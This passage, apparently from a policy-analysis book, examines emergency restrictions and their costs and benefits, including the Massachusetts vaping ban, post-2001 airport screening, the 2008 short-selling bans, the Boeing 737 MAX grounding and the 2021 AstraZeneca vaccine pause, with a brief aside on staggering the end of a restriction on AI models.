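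In September 2019 officials did not know *r*, because they did not know whether legal vapes were causing the lung disease. Suppose Kher's fear was right and a month of legal vaping did 20 units of harm, twice as much as smoking. The 100 vapers would suffer 2,000 units of harm without the ban and 1,350 with it. The ban would therefore prevent 650 units if the fear was right, but add 15 if it was wrong. It would reduce expected harm if the fear had more than about a 2 percent chance of being right.

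These numbers made a ban on nicotine vapes easy to defend on September 24. The ban became much harder to defend as the share of patients who reported using only nicotine shrank, and harder still after the CDC found vitamin E acetate in all 29 samples. The council lifted the ban about a month after the CDC's finding.

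## Airport screening after September 2001

Massachusetts ended its vaping ban after 78 days, but many of the airport security measures that the United States adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, are still in force. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) attributes the term "security theater", which describes these measures, to the security technologist Bruce Schneier. The concept is similar to compliance theater. Airport screening is a good case for distinguishing theater from protection because researchers have measured some of its costs and auditors have repeatedly tested whether it works.

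### A new agency in a year

President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19, 2001, ten weeks after the attacks. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it one year to put federal screeners at the passenger checkpoints of all 429 commercial airports, and until December 31, 2002, to begin screening every checked bag. Before the attacks, airports screened about 5 percent of checked bags. By January 1, 2003, they were screening more than 90 percent electronically, according to *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007).

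The main screening machines were about the size of an SUV and raised false alarms on almost 30 percent of bags, so a flight with 150 bags could produce about 45 false alarms. Airports that could not install the machines in time used swabs, dogs or hand searches. In most places passengers also had to take their bags to a separate screening area before or after check-in.

Congress does not seem to have relied on any estimate of what the screening would cost travelers. It wrote the deadlines into the act, and the 1993 executive order on cost estimates binds agencies, not Congress. TSA took over aviation security on February 17, 2002, and published its first rules five days later. GAO's report on those rules (GAO 2002) cites the order's emergency clause under the heading "Cost-benefit analysis". Four years later, a senior economist at the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department,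 said, "We really don't know a whole lot about the overall costs and benefits" (quoted in Stewart and Mueller, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, 2008).

### Separating inconvenience from fear

Air travel fell sharply after the attacks because people were afraid, so a before-and-after comparison would count losses caused by fear as effects of screening. Blalock and his colleagues used a sample of one in ten domestic tickets from 1999 to 2003 to compare airports that began screening bags at different times. New York's Kennedy airport started on October 29, 2002, and Atlanta about two months later. Nationwide fear would have reduced traffic at both, so a fall at Kennedy relative to Atlanta points to a local cause.

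That local cause might still have been a closed runway or a bad winter, so the economists also looked at connecting passengers, who take the same flights but don't go through security at that airport. A closed runway would put off both connecting passengers and people starting their trip at Kennedy, while baggage screening there would mainly put off the second group.

Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting a trip by about 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 11 percent. The number fell by about 9 percent at the fifty busiest airports, and by about 16 percent on trips under 500 miles from those airports, where driving is easiest. The number of connecting passengers did not fall significantly, and fares and flight schedules didn't change enough to explain the result. Replacing private checkpoint staff with federal screeners had no clear effect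 on passenger numbers.

The comparison covers only a few months. TSA announced no starting date for baggage screening at 33 of the 50 busiest airports, so the economists assumed January 1, 2003. After that date, almost every airport was screening bags, which left no comparison group. The economists expected passengers to return as airports improved their systems, but they could not test this.

### Two estimates of deaths on the road

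Driving is more dangerous than flying the same distance, so road deaths can rise when passengers drive instead of flying. Blalock and colleagues estimated that baggage screening prevented 3.2 million round trips by air in the last quarter of 2002. They multiplied this by 2.7 boardings per trip and by 15 road deaths for every million lost boardings, a rate from their earlier study of the aftermath of the attacks. The result was about 129 road deaths in three months.

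The estimate of 129 deaths is probably too high. The calculation applies the 6 percent loss to all of the quarter's passengers, although by the study's dates most large airports had not started screening bags. It is better read as an estimate for a full quarter with screening everywhere. Even then, it implies a great deal of driving. The median round trip in the data was about 2,430 miles, and about 1.5 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads at the time. If all 3.2 million travelers had driven that far, each alone in a car, about 117 people would have died, which is still fewer than 129. Many must have stayed home or shared a car. But even a third of 129 would be more than forty deaths a quarter, and a count of late flights and unhappy passengers would not include them.

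The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had already estimated road deaths after the attacks themselves. His *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) compared fatal crashes with the usual number for each month. It concluded that about 350 people died on the road in the last three months of 2001 because they avoided flying, more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, miles driven had risen by nearly 3 percent, with the largest increases on rural interstate highways, which suggests long trips. Gigerenzer later put the total for the first year at about 1,500 deaths.

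These figures also depend heavily on the baseline, and other calculations for the same three months give about 1,000. A published reply to the estimate is subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, referring to the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. National figures showing that flying fell while road deaths rose can't establish that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

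Fear of terrorism does not always lead people to drive more. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, report that Spaniards avoided trains after the 2004 Madrid bombings without driving more. After the 2005 London bombings, some people switched to bicycles, and 214 more cyclists than expected were killed or injured in six months.

Gigerenzer estimated the effect of fear, while Blalock and his colleagues estimated the effect of a policy that began a year later. The deaths caused by fear therefore belong in the baseline and should not be added to the 129. The two effects are not perfectly separate, because airports had also become slower by late 2001, when airlines told passengers to arrive as much as two hours early. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time* simulated the effect of delay alone and found that airlines' share of travelers on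 the routes studied was 49 percent when inspection took ten minutes and 32 percent when it took two hours.

### What undercover testers found

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The Department of Homeland Security reassigned TSA's acting head. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, could not disclose the classified results in public, but he called them "disappointing and troubling" in his testimony to Congress, *TSA: Security Gaps* (Roth, 2015). He said the testers were auditors without special training, and that equipment, procedures and staff had all failed.

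A real attacker's chance of success may be lower than 95 percent, because investigators may uncover the plot before anyone reaches the airport and because an attacker who fears prison may be visibly more nervous than a tester. Roth did not want to abolish the checkpoint. He pointed out that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers had been unknown to the intelligence agencies, so someone has to screen every passenger in some way.

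His findings on checked bags concern the policy that had driven passengers away. In 2014 his office found no improvement since its 2009 report, even though the government had spent more than $550 million in the meantime. TSA also could not independently judge whether its machines detected explosives to the required standard.

The inspector general's next round of checkpoint tests again found weaknesses in equipment and staff performance, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening*. A 2019 audit identified nine weaknesses found in covert tests that TSA had not formally resolved by September 2018. In November 2026, auditors reported that TSA had failed to enforce its own vetting rules for workers at about 20 airports, and some people kept active security badges for months despite disqualifying notices (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security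 badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). These audits don't provide a current detection rate, because the results of the newer tests are mostly secret and the equipment has changed.

### Deterrence and reassurance

Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation in Denver, told Rahmanan that screening is not theater, though he sees "valid benefits to a little bit of theater". A checkpoint that misses most weapons can still deter an attacker who expects to be caught. Price points out that hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government introduced universal screening that January. Screening probably caused some of the drop, but in February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a common destination for hijackers, also agreed to prosecute or return them.

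Deterrence is hard to measure, as Price says, but it leaves some evidence. Captured plans and interrogations can show whether plotters dropped an idea because of a particular measure. Researchers can also check whether attempts fall first in the places that adopt a measure first, and whether attackers switch to trains or stadiums. The absence of attacks is weak evidence of deterrence on its own, because we would also see no attacks if hardly anyone was trying.

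Screening could save lives by reassuring travelers, even if it never stopped a terrorist. If Gigerenzer's estimate is roughly right, a visible measure that persuaded a third of the frightened drivers to fly again would have prevented about 500 deaths in the first year. Surveys found that travelers felt safer. In a 2004 poll publicized by a government employees' union, 59 percent said they felt safer with federal screeners than with private ones.

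People's decisions about whether to fly are better evidence. Passenger numbers fell when baggage screening began and barely changed when federal staff took over checkpoints, which suggests that reassurance did not outweigh inconvenience. By late 2002, though, the most frightened travelers may already have returned, leaving fewer people to reassure. Researchers could have separated the two effects at seven airports that screened bags out of sight, at no extra trouble to passengers. They could have told some travelers there about the hidden machines and asked whether they were now more willing to fly.

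### Cockpit doors and air marshals

The same emergency led to two measures against hijackers who had already boarded. Airlines had to fit more than 6,000 planes with reinforced cockpit doors, and the government greatly expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers. Stewart and Mueller estimated each measure's cost per life saved.

Stewart and Mueller assumed that without new security, an attack like September 11 would kill 3,000 people every ten years, or 300 a year. They credited intelligence, screening and other measures before boarding with removing half of that risk. They divided the other half equally among cockpit doors, resistance by crew and passengers, and air marshals, which gives each 16.67 percent. But marshals can help only on the flights they take, which Stewart and Mueller generously put at 10 percent, so the marshals' share falls to 1.67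 percent.

| | Reinforced cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Expected lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

US regulators typically accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors pass easily and the marshals fail.

The equal shares and the rate of one attack per decade are both guesses. At one attack per century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved and the marshals $1.8 billion. The ratio between them stays the same because attack frequency changes both figures by the same factor, as would counting damage to buildings and businesses. To pass, marshals would have to be the only measure that works and ride on more than 30 percent of flights, whereas the doors pass if they remove at least 1.33 percent of the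 risk. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than either dollar figure, and an official can often rank two options in an emergency without knowing how likely the danger is.

The calculation doesn't directly measure whether marshals deter hijackers, who don't know which flights have them. It also leaves out the harm that cockpit doors can cause. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Stewart and Mueller estimate that the doors save that many American lives in three years, but their estimate is based on an attack that has not recurred.

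### A test for theater

TSA defends its record partly by citing the thousands of prohibited items its officers find each year, such as a knife hidden in a toothpaste tube. This count measures activity. It rises when officers become more alert, but also when more passengers forget what is in their bags, and it excludes the items officers miss. Companies may be tempted to defend their records the same way, by reporting how many controls they have documented under Sarbanes-Oxley.

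A better test asks whether the activity changes the risk, and whether anyone would notice if it did not.

| Measure | Does it change the risk? | Would anyone notice if it did not? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced cockpit doors | Very probably, since they keep hijackers from the controls | Yes, engineers can test a door's strength directly |
| Screening of checked bags | Probably, by an unknown amount | Only through undercover tests, because TSA could not check its machines independently in 2014 |
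| Officers who watch passengers for suspicious behavior | Doubtful: GAO reviewed more than 400 studies and found that the signs they look for might not work | Auditors did, but the program had cost about $878 million by 2012 |
| Air marshals | Slightly, unless they deter many hijackers | Hardly, because there are few attempts to stop and nobody measures deterrence |

A measure that fails only the second part is not necessarily theater. It may work well, but officials have no way to find out, and they will probably keep it either way. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that decision-makers are too afraid of public reaction to relax security measures that aren't worth their cost.

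Removing a measure without testing it can be a mistake too. Schneier lists removing shoes among the rules that don't make anyone safer, and in 2025 the government let passengers keep their shoes on. WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes on policy* (2026) reports that a classified audit then found the change had created a new vulnerability. If the audit is right, the old rule provided some security, even though millions of travelers thought it was only for show.

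CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key finding from that audit to 13 people, none of them TSA's leaders. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem told lawmakers that the department had carried out all the audit's recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. The month before, he had complained that for five months he had been unable to discuss the problem properly with the agency that had to fix it.

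## The 2008 emergency bans on short selling

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return them. The seller makes money if the price has fallen by then and loses money if it has risen.

In September 2008, during the worst weeks of the financial crisis, the United States banned short selling in the shares of hundreds of financial companies. Many other countries imposed similar bans. Economists could measure the effects of these bans unusually well, whereas nobody can count the attacks that airport screening deters. Exchanges record every trade, and most of the bans covered only some shares, so economists could compare those shares with the rest.

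### A ban overnight

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on Monday, September 15. On Thursday, Britain's regulator announced a ban on short sales of 32 financial stocks. That evening, after the American markets had closed, the SEC banned short sales of almost 800 companies' stocks, effective immediately. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, promised in the announcement that the order would "restore equilibrium to markets" (SEC, 2008).

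The SEC believed that short sellers were pushing financial shares below their true value. This could be especially dangerous for a bank, because a collapsing share price can cause it to breach its capital requirements and force it to sell assets at a loss.

*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) describes how hastily the SEC acted. The SEC said its order covered 799 stocks, but the list contained only 797. Over the next few days the exchanges added more than 130, including financial companies the SEC had overlooked and industrial companies with lending businesses, such as General Motors. Eight companies asked to be removed from the list.

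The SEC did avoid one old mistake by exempting registered market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at any time, from the 2008 ban. The New York Stock Exchange had included market makers when it banned short selling in 1931. Buyers realized that few people could sell to them, and drove prices up.

The order was also brief. It initially ran for ten business days, and the law allowed at most thirty calendar days. On October 2, the SEC extended it to the third business day after Congress enacted its planned bank rescue, or October 17 at the latest (Posner 2008, *SEC extends emergency orders re short sales and issuer repurchases*). The president signed the rescue on October 3, so the ban ended on October 8, after fourteen trading days.

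### What trading cost

Boehmer and his colleagues paired 727 stocks covered by the SEC's short-selling ban with 727 that were never covered. The stocks in each pair traded on the same exchange and had a similar market value and trading volume. They used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups from August to October 2008.

Market makers could still sell short, so short selling did not stop completely. Among the largest quarter of the companies covered by the ban, it fell from 28.2 percent of trading to 6.6 percent. The table shows how much the bid-ask spread would have cost an investor who bought and then sold $10,000 worth of shares in companies of this size.

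| | Outside the ban period | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned stocks | $29 | $76 | +$47 |
| Similar stocks without a ban | $23 | $30 | +$7 |

The difference is $40, or $35 after the economists adjust for other differences between the stocks. Short selling and trading costs both barely changed among the smallest quarter of companies. This is evidence that the ban caused the increase, because general fear about financial companies would probably have raised trading costs for the small ones too.

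The exemption for market makers did not prevent the damage because many firms do the same job without registering. They use fast computer programs to offer shares for sale, often before they own any, and the ban stopped them. The registered dealers then had less competition and could charge more. About 15 of the 35 extra dollars, on average across all the banned stocks, were a transfer from investors to dealers. The loss to society comes mainly from worthwhile trades that people gave up, which the spread doesn't measure.

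The study's data allow a rough estimate of the total added trading cost. Trading in the stocks on the original list averaged about $27 billion a day, or $380 billion over the whole ban. An investor pays half of the round-trip cost on each trade, so a round-trip increase of $35 per $10,000 comes to about $660 million. For the eight largest financial companies in the sample, however, the increase was only $6 per $10,000, which would bring the total to about $110 million. The true total is probably closer to this lower figure because the biggest companies' shares trade the most.

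### Share prices and the bank rescue

The SEC wanted to stop share prices from falling. On September 19, the first day of the ban, the banned stocks rose by 6.7 percent, while the matched stocks rose by 3.5 percent. But on the same day Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson announced the bank rescue that became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Investors would pay more for a bank that the government was about to help. The rescue is therefore a confounder, because it affected the banned stocks at the same time as the ban and could also explain why they rose more.

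The two explanations imply different price movements after October 9, when short selling resumed. If the ban had been inflating prices, they should have fallen. They didn't, and by the end of the year the banned stocks had outperformed the others by about 30 percent. Boehmer and his colleagues consider this a reasonable estimate of what the government's support was worth.

They also looked at 62 stocks that the exchanges added to the list later. Many belonged to companies like General Electric and IBM, which had less to gain from a bank rescue. These stocks did not rise when they were added, and they did worse than their matched stocks during the ban. This comparison has its own weakness, because a company that asks for protection from short sellers may make investors suspect that it needs protection.

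Trading costs are easier to interpret. They fell in the first week after the ban ended and kept falling for two more weeks, and the government announced no major new policy around that date. If the rescue had caused the high costs, we would not expect them to have fallen then.

### Bans in other countries

Other countries offer a better test of the effect on prices, because few of them announced a bank rescue on the day they banned short selling. In *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, Beber and Pagano (2011) used daily data on 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Japan, Spain and South Korea banned short sales of all shares, most European countries banned them only for financial companies, and Sweden and Hong Kong had no ban. Canada ended its ban on the same day as the United States, Britain kept its ban until January 2009, and Germany's was still in force that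 June.

Outside the United States, banned stocks did no better than exempt ones overall. In one comparison, they did worse in countries that banned only "naked" short sales, in which the seller has not borrowed the shares. The American gains are therefore more likely to have come from the rescue than from the ban.

The bans also made trading more expensive abroad, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. In twelve countries that restricted only financial stocks, Beber and Pagano first estimated that a full ban widened the spread by 2.75 percentage points. The estimate fell to 0.46 points once they allowed for changes that affected all stocks on the same day, so the crisis itself accounted for about five-sixths of the apparent cost. A comparison of matched stocks in the 50 days on either side of each ban produced an estimate roughly twice the 0.46-point figure.

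Regulators may also ban short selling just when shares are becoming hard to trade for other reasons. Beber and Pagano tried to correct for this by predicting each ban from earlier signs of stress in the country's banks, and still found that bans widened spreads.

Some investors could use options to profit from a falling price without selling shares short, and regulators mostly left options alone. Full bans widened the spread about three times as much for stocks without options as for stocks with them. Before imposing a ban, officials could have checked which stocks had options to help predict its collateral cost.

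The bans also slowed price discovery, the process by which news about a company gets into its share price. If the price absorbs news at once, this week's change does not help predict next week's. Beber and Pagano found price changes consistent with this for 53 percent of stocks without a ban but only 39 percent of stocks under one. The delay was greatest when markets were falling.

Whether this delay is a collateral cost depends on the ban's aim. Regulators who thought the bad news was exaggerated wanted prices to reflect it more slowly. But if the news was accurate, anyone who bought the shares in the meantime paid too much.

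In the American study, trading costs rose for all but the smallest companies, while Beber and Pagano found the greatest harm among small ones. Boehmer and his colleagues point out that Japan and South Korea, whose bans lasted more than seven months, account for 62 percent of the ban days in the international data, and the United States for only 1 percent. An average over many countries can therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a brief ban in one of them.

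Beber and Pagano also found that spreads were narrower where regulators made short sellers disclose their positions. That makes disclosure a promising alternative to a ban, since it also leaves people free to trade. However, many countries introduced the two together, which makes their effects harder to separate.

### Cox's regret and the case for acting at once

On December 31, 2008, less than three months after the ban ended, Cox told Reuters that "on balance the commission would not do it again". He said the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits, though the full effects might take years to understand, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC’s Cox Looks Back In Anger* (2008). A week earlier he had called the ban the biggest mistake of his tenure. In *SEC Chief Defends His Restraint* (2008), he said he had agreed to it reluctantly, under intense pressure from Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman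 Ben Bernanke. Wrightson's *Christopher Cox* quotes him as saying they believed that without action "at that instant" the banks could fail and there would be "nothing left to save".

Break-even analysis partly supports their argument. If a wave of bank failures would have cost $500 billion, lowering its probability by 0.13 percentage points would have justified the ban's trading costs, even at the high estimate of $660 million. Officials facing a panic could reasonably have expected the ban to do that much.

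The case against the ban therefore depends less on its cost than on the evidence that it didn't work. Barr (2008) notes that financial shares lost a quarter of their value while it was in force. They might have lost more without it, so the matched comparisons are better evidence. But if the ban calmed the whole market, it would have helped the unbanned stocks too, and the comparisons would miss that benefit. The results from abroad make a large benefit of this kind less likely but don't rule it out.

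Officials had no time for a new study on the night of September 18, but they already had some evidence to draw on. A 2007 study of 46 stock markets had found that prices absorb bad news more slowly where short selling is restricted. The SEC had also run something close to a trial when it restricted naked short selling in 19 financial stocks from July to mid-August 2008. Researchers later found that this order, too, had made the stocks harder to trade, using data the SEC could have examined in the month before Lehman failed.

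### March 2020

When share prices collapsed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators had more than a decade of research on the earlier bans. On March 30, 2020, SEC chairman Jay Clayton said the United States should not ban short selling (Johnson, 2020, *U.S. markets watchdog Clayton says SEC should not ban short-selling of shares*). Germany and Britain did not ban it either.

Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain banned short selling in 2020. Italy began with a list of 85 companies, according to *Banning Cassandra from the Market* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020), which explains that regulators saw the bans as a way to protect investors' confidence and keep shares easy to trade. The second aim is surprising, since studies of the 2008 bans had found that they made shares harder to trade. The six countries soon extended their bans to all stocks and kept them until May 18, according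 to *Short-Selling Bans in Europe* (Della Corte, Kosowski and Rapanos, 2020).

The 2020 bans also made shares harder to trade. *The 2020 Short Selling Bans* (2022), a study by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found that they widened spreads by 7.5 percent, much less than in the United States in 2008, when spreads on large banned stocks more than doubled. But Spolaore and Le Moign's *Market impacts of the 2020 short selling bans* (2023) found that the harm persisted after the bans ended. It also found a benefit, which was that share prices became less volatile. Le Moign was also the contact for ESMA's study, and the two papers use similar methods, so they are probably not independent evidence.

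Researchers disagree about how the bans affected share prices. Spolaore and Le Moign found no effect, while Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2020), in *Banning Cassandra from the Market*, found that banned stocks did worse than others. *Short Sale Ban as Protection from Market Crash* reports that the bans raised returns, as regulators had hoped, but that returns also rose when the bans ended. If the bans had been propping up prices, returns should have fallen when they ended, so something else may have been lifting shares in those countries both times.

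The bans may also have hurt the banks that such bans are often meant to protect. *The Regulator's Dilemma* finds that the bans increased standard measures of how much an investor could lose on a very bad day. Banks must hold capital against that risk, so a sharp rise in it leaves them more vulnerable.

American regulators seem to have learned more from 2008 than these six European ones. In May 2023, when shares in US regional banks were falling and some bankers and lawyers wanted a new ban, SEC chair Gary Gensler said the agency was not considering one. His reason was that similar restrictions had not worked, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Isn't Considering Short-Selling Ban* (2023). James Overdahl, a former SEC chief economist, told Fox Business there was "compelling evidence" that the 2008 ban was counterproductive (*SEC Staff Throw Cold Water on Calls for Ban on Short Selling*).

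### Writing an order that researchers can measure

Gensler and Overdahl had evidence to cite partly because of how the SEC wrote its order. A public list showed which stocks the ban covered, so economists could compare them with similar stocks it left out. The ban also had fixed start and end dates, so they could test its effects when it began and again when it ended, and the bank rescue did not confound the second test. The SEC did not have to plan a study or delay the ban to make this possible.

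The list could have been even more useful, but it covered nearly every company in most financial industries. Boehmer and his colleagues therefore found only 62 pairs of banned and unbanned stocks in the same industry. Trading costs in those pairs rose by $10 per $10,000, a small increase that was only marginally significant. The 2020 bans made comparison harder. Once they covered all of a country's shares, researchers had to use other countries for comparison, and the pandemic was not equally severe everywhere.

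A regulator can safely create a comparison group when it lifts a ban, whereas leaving some banks unprotected at the height of a panic would be hard to defend. The SEC could have lifted the ban for a random half of the stocks it covered on October 8 and for the rest a week later, still within the thirty-day limit. Because the split was random, any difference between the halves too large to be luck would have been due to the ban.

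Officials could end an AI restriction the same way, by restoring access to randomly chosen groups of customers a few days apart. The June 2026 letter named the two models it covered but set no end date, and Fable 5 came back for everyone at once. A staggered return would have kept some people waiting longer, but it would have shown how much they were losing. The company would also have to keep records of use, because outsiders cannot see every request to an AI model the way an exchange sees every trade.

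## The Boeing 737 MAX and the AstraZeneca vaccine: acting late and acting fast

The SEC banned short selling in 2008 before it knew whether a ban would help. Ten years later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a written forecast of fatal crashes but let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying, and 157 people died in the next crash. This was a false negative, a failure to restrict something dangerous. In March 2021, many European governments paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine within days of a safety warning, although delaying vaccinations could also kill people. In both cases, officials had to compare the risk of a product with the risk of withdrawing it.

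### A forecast of fifteen crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The plane was a Boeing 737 MAX, a model airlines had flown for seventeen months. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, software that Boeing had not told pilots about. MCAS pushes the plane's nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a failed sensor could make it force the nose down repeatedly.

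On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do if the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, starts moving on its own. The directive did not mention MCAS, because officials thought an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency. The FAA also decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), FAA staff estimated in December that without a redesign there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 planes with a life of 30 years. They also assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS went wrong, and that a crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground.

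That forecast was for a fleet that was never repaired, but the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 plane-years. About 350 planes flying for seven months would add up to roughly 200 plane-years, so by the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2 percent.

### Why the planes kept flying

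The review board that considered the forecast judged the risk "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the new software. The House Transportation Committee (2020) published the form recording the board's reasoning in a hearing record. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, wrote in the same record that such a forecast is only one of the agency's tools. He said the FAA would never accept a risk of more accidents without acting, and that it had acted by issuing the directive.

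Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that pilots "are part of the system". He was not familiar with the details of the forecast, and the FAA would not tell the committee which other senior officials had seen it. The people who could have grounded the planes may therefore never have considered the forecast.

In the 2020 report, the committee's Democratic staff accuse the FAA and Boeing of gambling with public safety. The report's most damaging evidence concerns the assumption about pilots. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot faced the fault in a simulator and took more than ten seconds to respond, which he described as "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to recognize and react to a moving stabilizer in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA or airlines. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max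 Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had concluded 99 out of 100 crews could react successfully within ten seconds.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had cut off power to the stabilizer, as the directive described, but still lost control, according to a hearing memo from the House Transportation Committee (2019). By then airlines had 387 MAX planes, nearly 150 more than at the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after regulators in China and Europe had done so.

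### Whether a grounding would have passed the break-even test

The benefit and cost of a grounding both grow with the number of planes and months, so comparing them for one plane over one month is enough. The FAA's forecast implies about 0.0017 deaths per plane per month. If each life is worth $10 million, the top of the range that US regulators usually accept, grounding one plane for a month is worth about $17,000. If an idle plane costs its airline and passengers $400,000 a month, a figure chosen for illustration, the grounding would cost about 24 times as much as it was worth.

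The answer depends mostly on how many crews would fail, since the forecast deaths rise in proportion.

| Crews that fail to respond properly | Benefit of grounding one plane for a month |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | $17,000 |
| 10 in 100 | $170,000 |
| 24 in 100 | About $400,000, the break-even point |
| 50 in 100 | $850,000 |

In December 2018, officials had reason to doubt the FAA's assumption. Two Lion Air crews had met the fault in the same plane on consecutive days, and the first landed safely but the second crashed. Indonesian investigators had described both flights in a preliminary report in late November. Two crews are a tiny sample, and neither had seen the FAA's directive, but one failure in two attempts is hard to reconcile with an assumed failure rate of one in 100.

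The crash record supported the same conclusion. In the seventeen months before the Lion Air crash, airlines had at most about 240 of these planes, which amounts to at most about 340 years of flying in total. One crash in that time is at least 28 times the forecast rate. The FAA's directive after the crash may have made flying safer, but it would have had to remove more than 96 percent of the danger to bring the rate down to the forecast. The crash could also have been bad luck, since a single event is weak evidence about a rate.

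A direct test would have been better than either argument. The FAA could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, triggered the fault without warning and counted how many recovered. Boeing's simulator had reproduced the fault in 2012, so the FAA could probably have done this within weeks. Asking Boeing for its own test results would have taken even less time.

### What the later grounding cost

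The planes were grounded for twenty months. A Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that a software fix might take about six weeks, but the review after the second crash identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the accidents, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

In January 2020 Boeing estimated its own costs from the grounding at more than $18 billion. About $8 billion of that was compensation for airlines, which is a transfer but gives a rough idea of the airlines' losses. Most of the rest came from building planes more slowly. The total excludes passengers' inconvenience. The pandemic also made the final months of the grounding cheaper than they would normally have been, because airlines had more planes than they could use.

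Boeing had to repair the planes in any case, so an earlier grounding would have added only the cost of the extra months, not the full $18 billion. Grounding about 350 planes in December instead of March would have added three months, or roughly $420 million at $400,000 per plane per month. It would also have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight, a benefit of about $1.6 billion at $10 million per life. The FAA could not have known in December that a second crash was coming, so this calculation measures the cost of its error, not whether its decision was reasonable.

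### The vaccine pause of March 2021

In early 2021, European countries were vaccinating people against COVID-19 with several products, including one from AstraZeneca, later called Vaxzevria. On March 11 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, began investigating blood clots in people who had received it. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* reports that 17 of the 27 EU countries had suspended the vaccine by March 16. The EMA announced on March 18 that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of these countries soon resumed using it.

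The danger was real, although ordinary clots were no more common than expected. A few people had developed very unusual clots along with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) says nine of the cases it examined were fatal, and most occurred in women and in people under 55. Among people under 50, doctors had reported twelve cases of clots in the veins of the brain within two weeks of vaccination, when only one or two were expected by chance.

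In early April the best estimate was one severe clot for every 250,000 people vaccinated and one death for every million, according to Technology Networks' *Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine*. By April 23 the European Medicines Agency's estimate was one clot in 100,000. Doctors had probably become better at recognizing and reporting the condition. The agency's *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) also describes a version of the calculation that allowed for unreported cases.

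### Clots compared with COVID-19

A clot risk of one in 100,000 has to be weighed against the risk of going without the vaccine. For each age group, the European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* compares the estimated number of hospital admissions, intensive care admissions and deaths the vaccine would prevent among 100,000 people with the expected number of clots. The agency's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) assumes that the vaccine is 80 percent effective and counts its benefits over four months.

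The agency repeated the comparison at three levels of infection.

| Level | New infections per 100,000 people per month | When Europe had this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 | September 2020 |
| Medium | 401 | March 2021 |
| High | 886 | January 2021 |

The vaccine prevents more illness when more people are catching the virus, but it causes the same number of clots. The benefits also rise steeply with age.

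The figures were easy to misread. A doctor commenting on an article at newsGP (2021), an Australian site for family doctors, thought that at the low infection rate the vaccine would cause 1.1 deaths from clots for each COVID-19 death it prevented among people in their fifties. The 1.1 was apparently the number of clots, fatal or not. About a quarter of clots were fatal in the early April figures, so the vaccine would have caused roughly 0.3 deaths for each one it prevented.

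British researchers had published a similar comparison earlier in April. The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) gives these figures for 100,000 people at low risk of infection.

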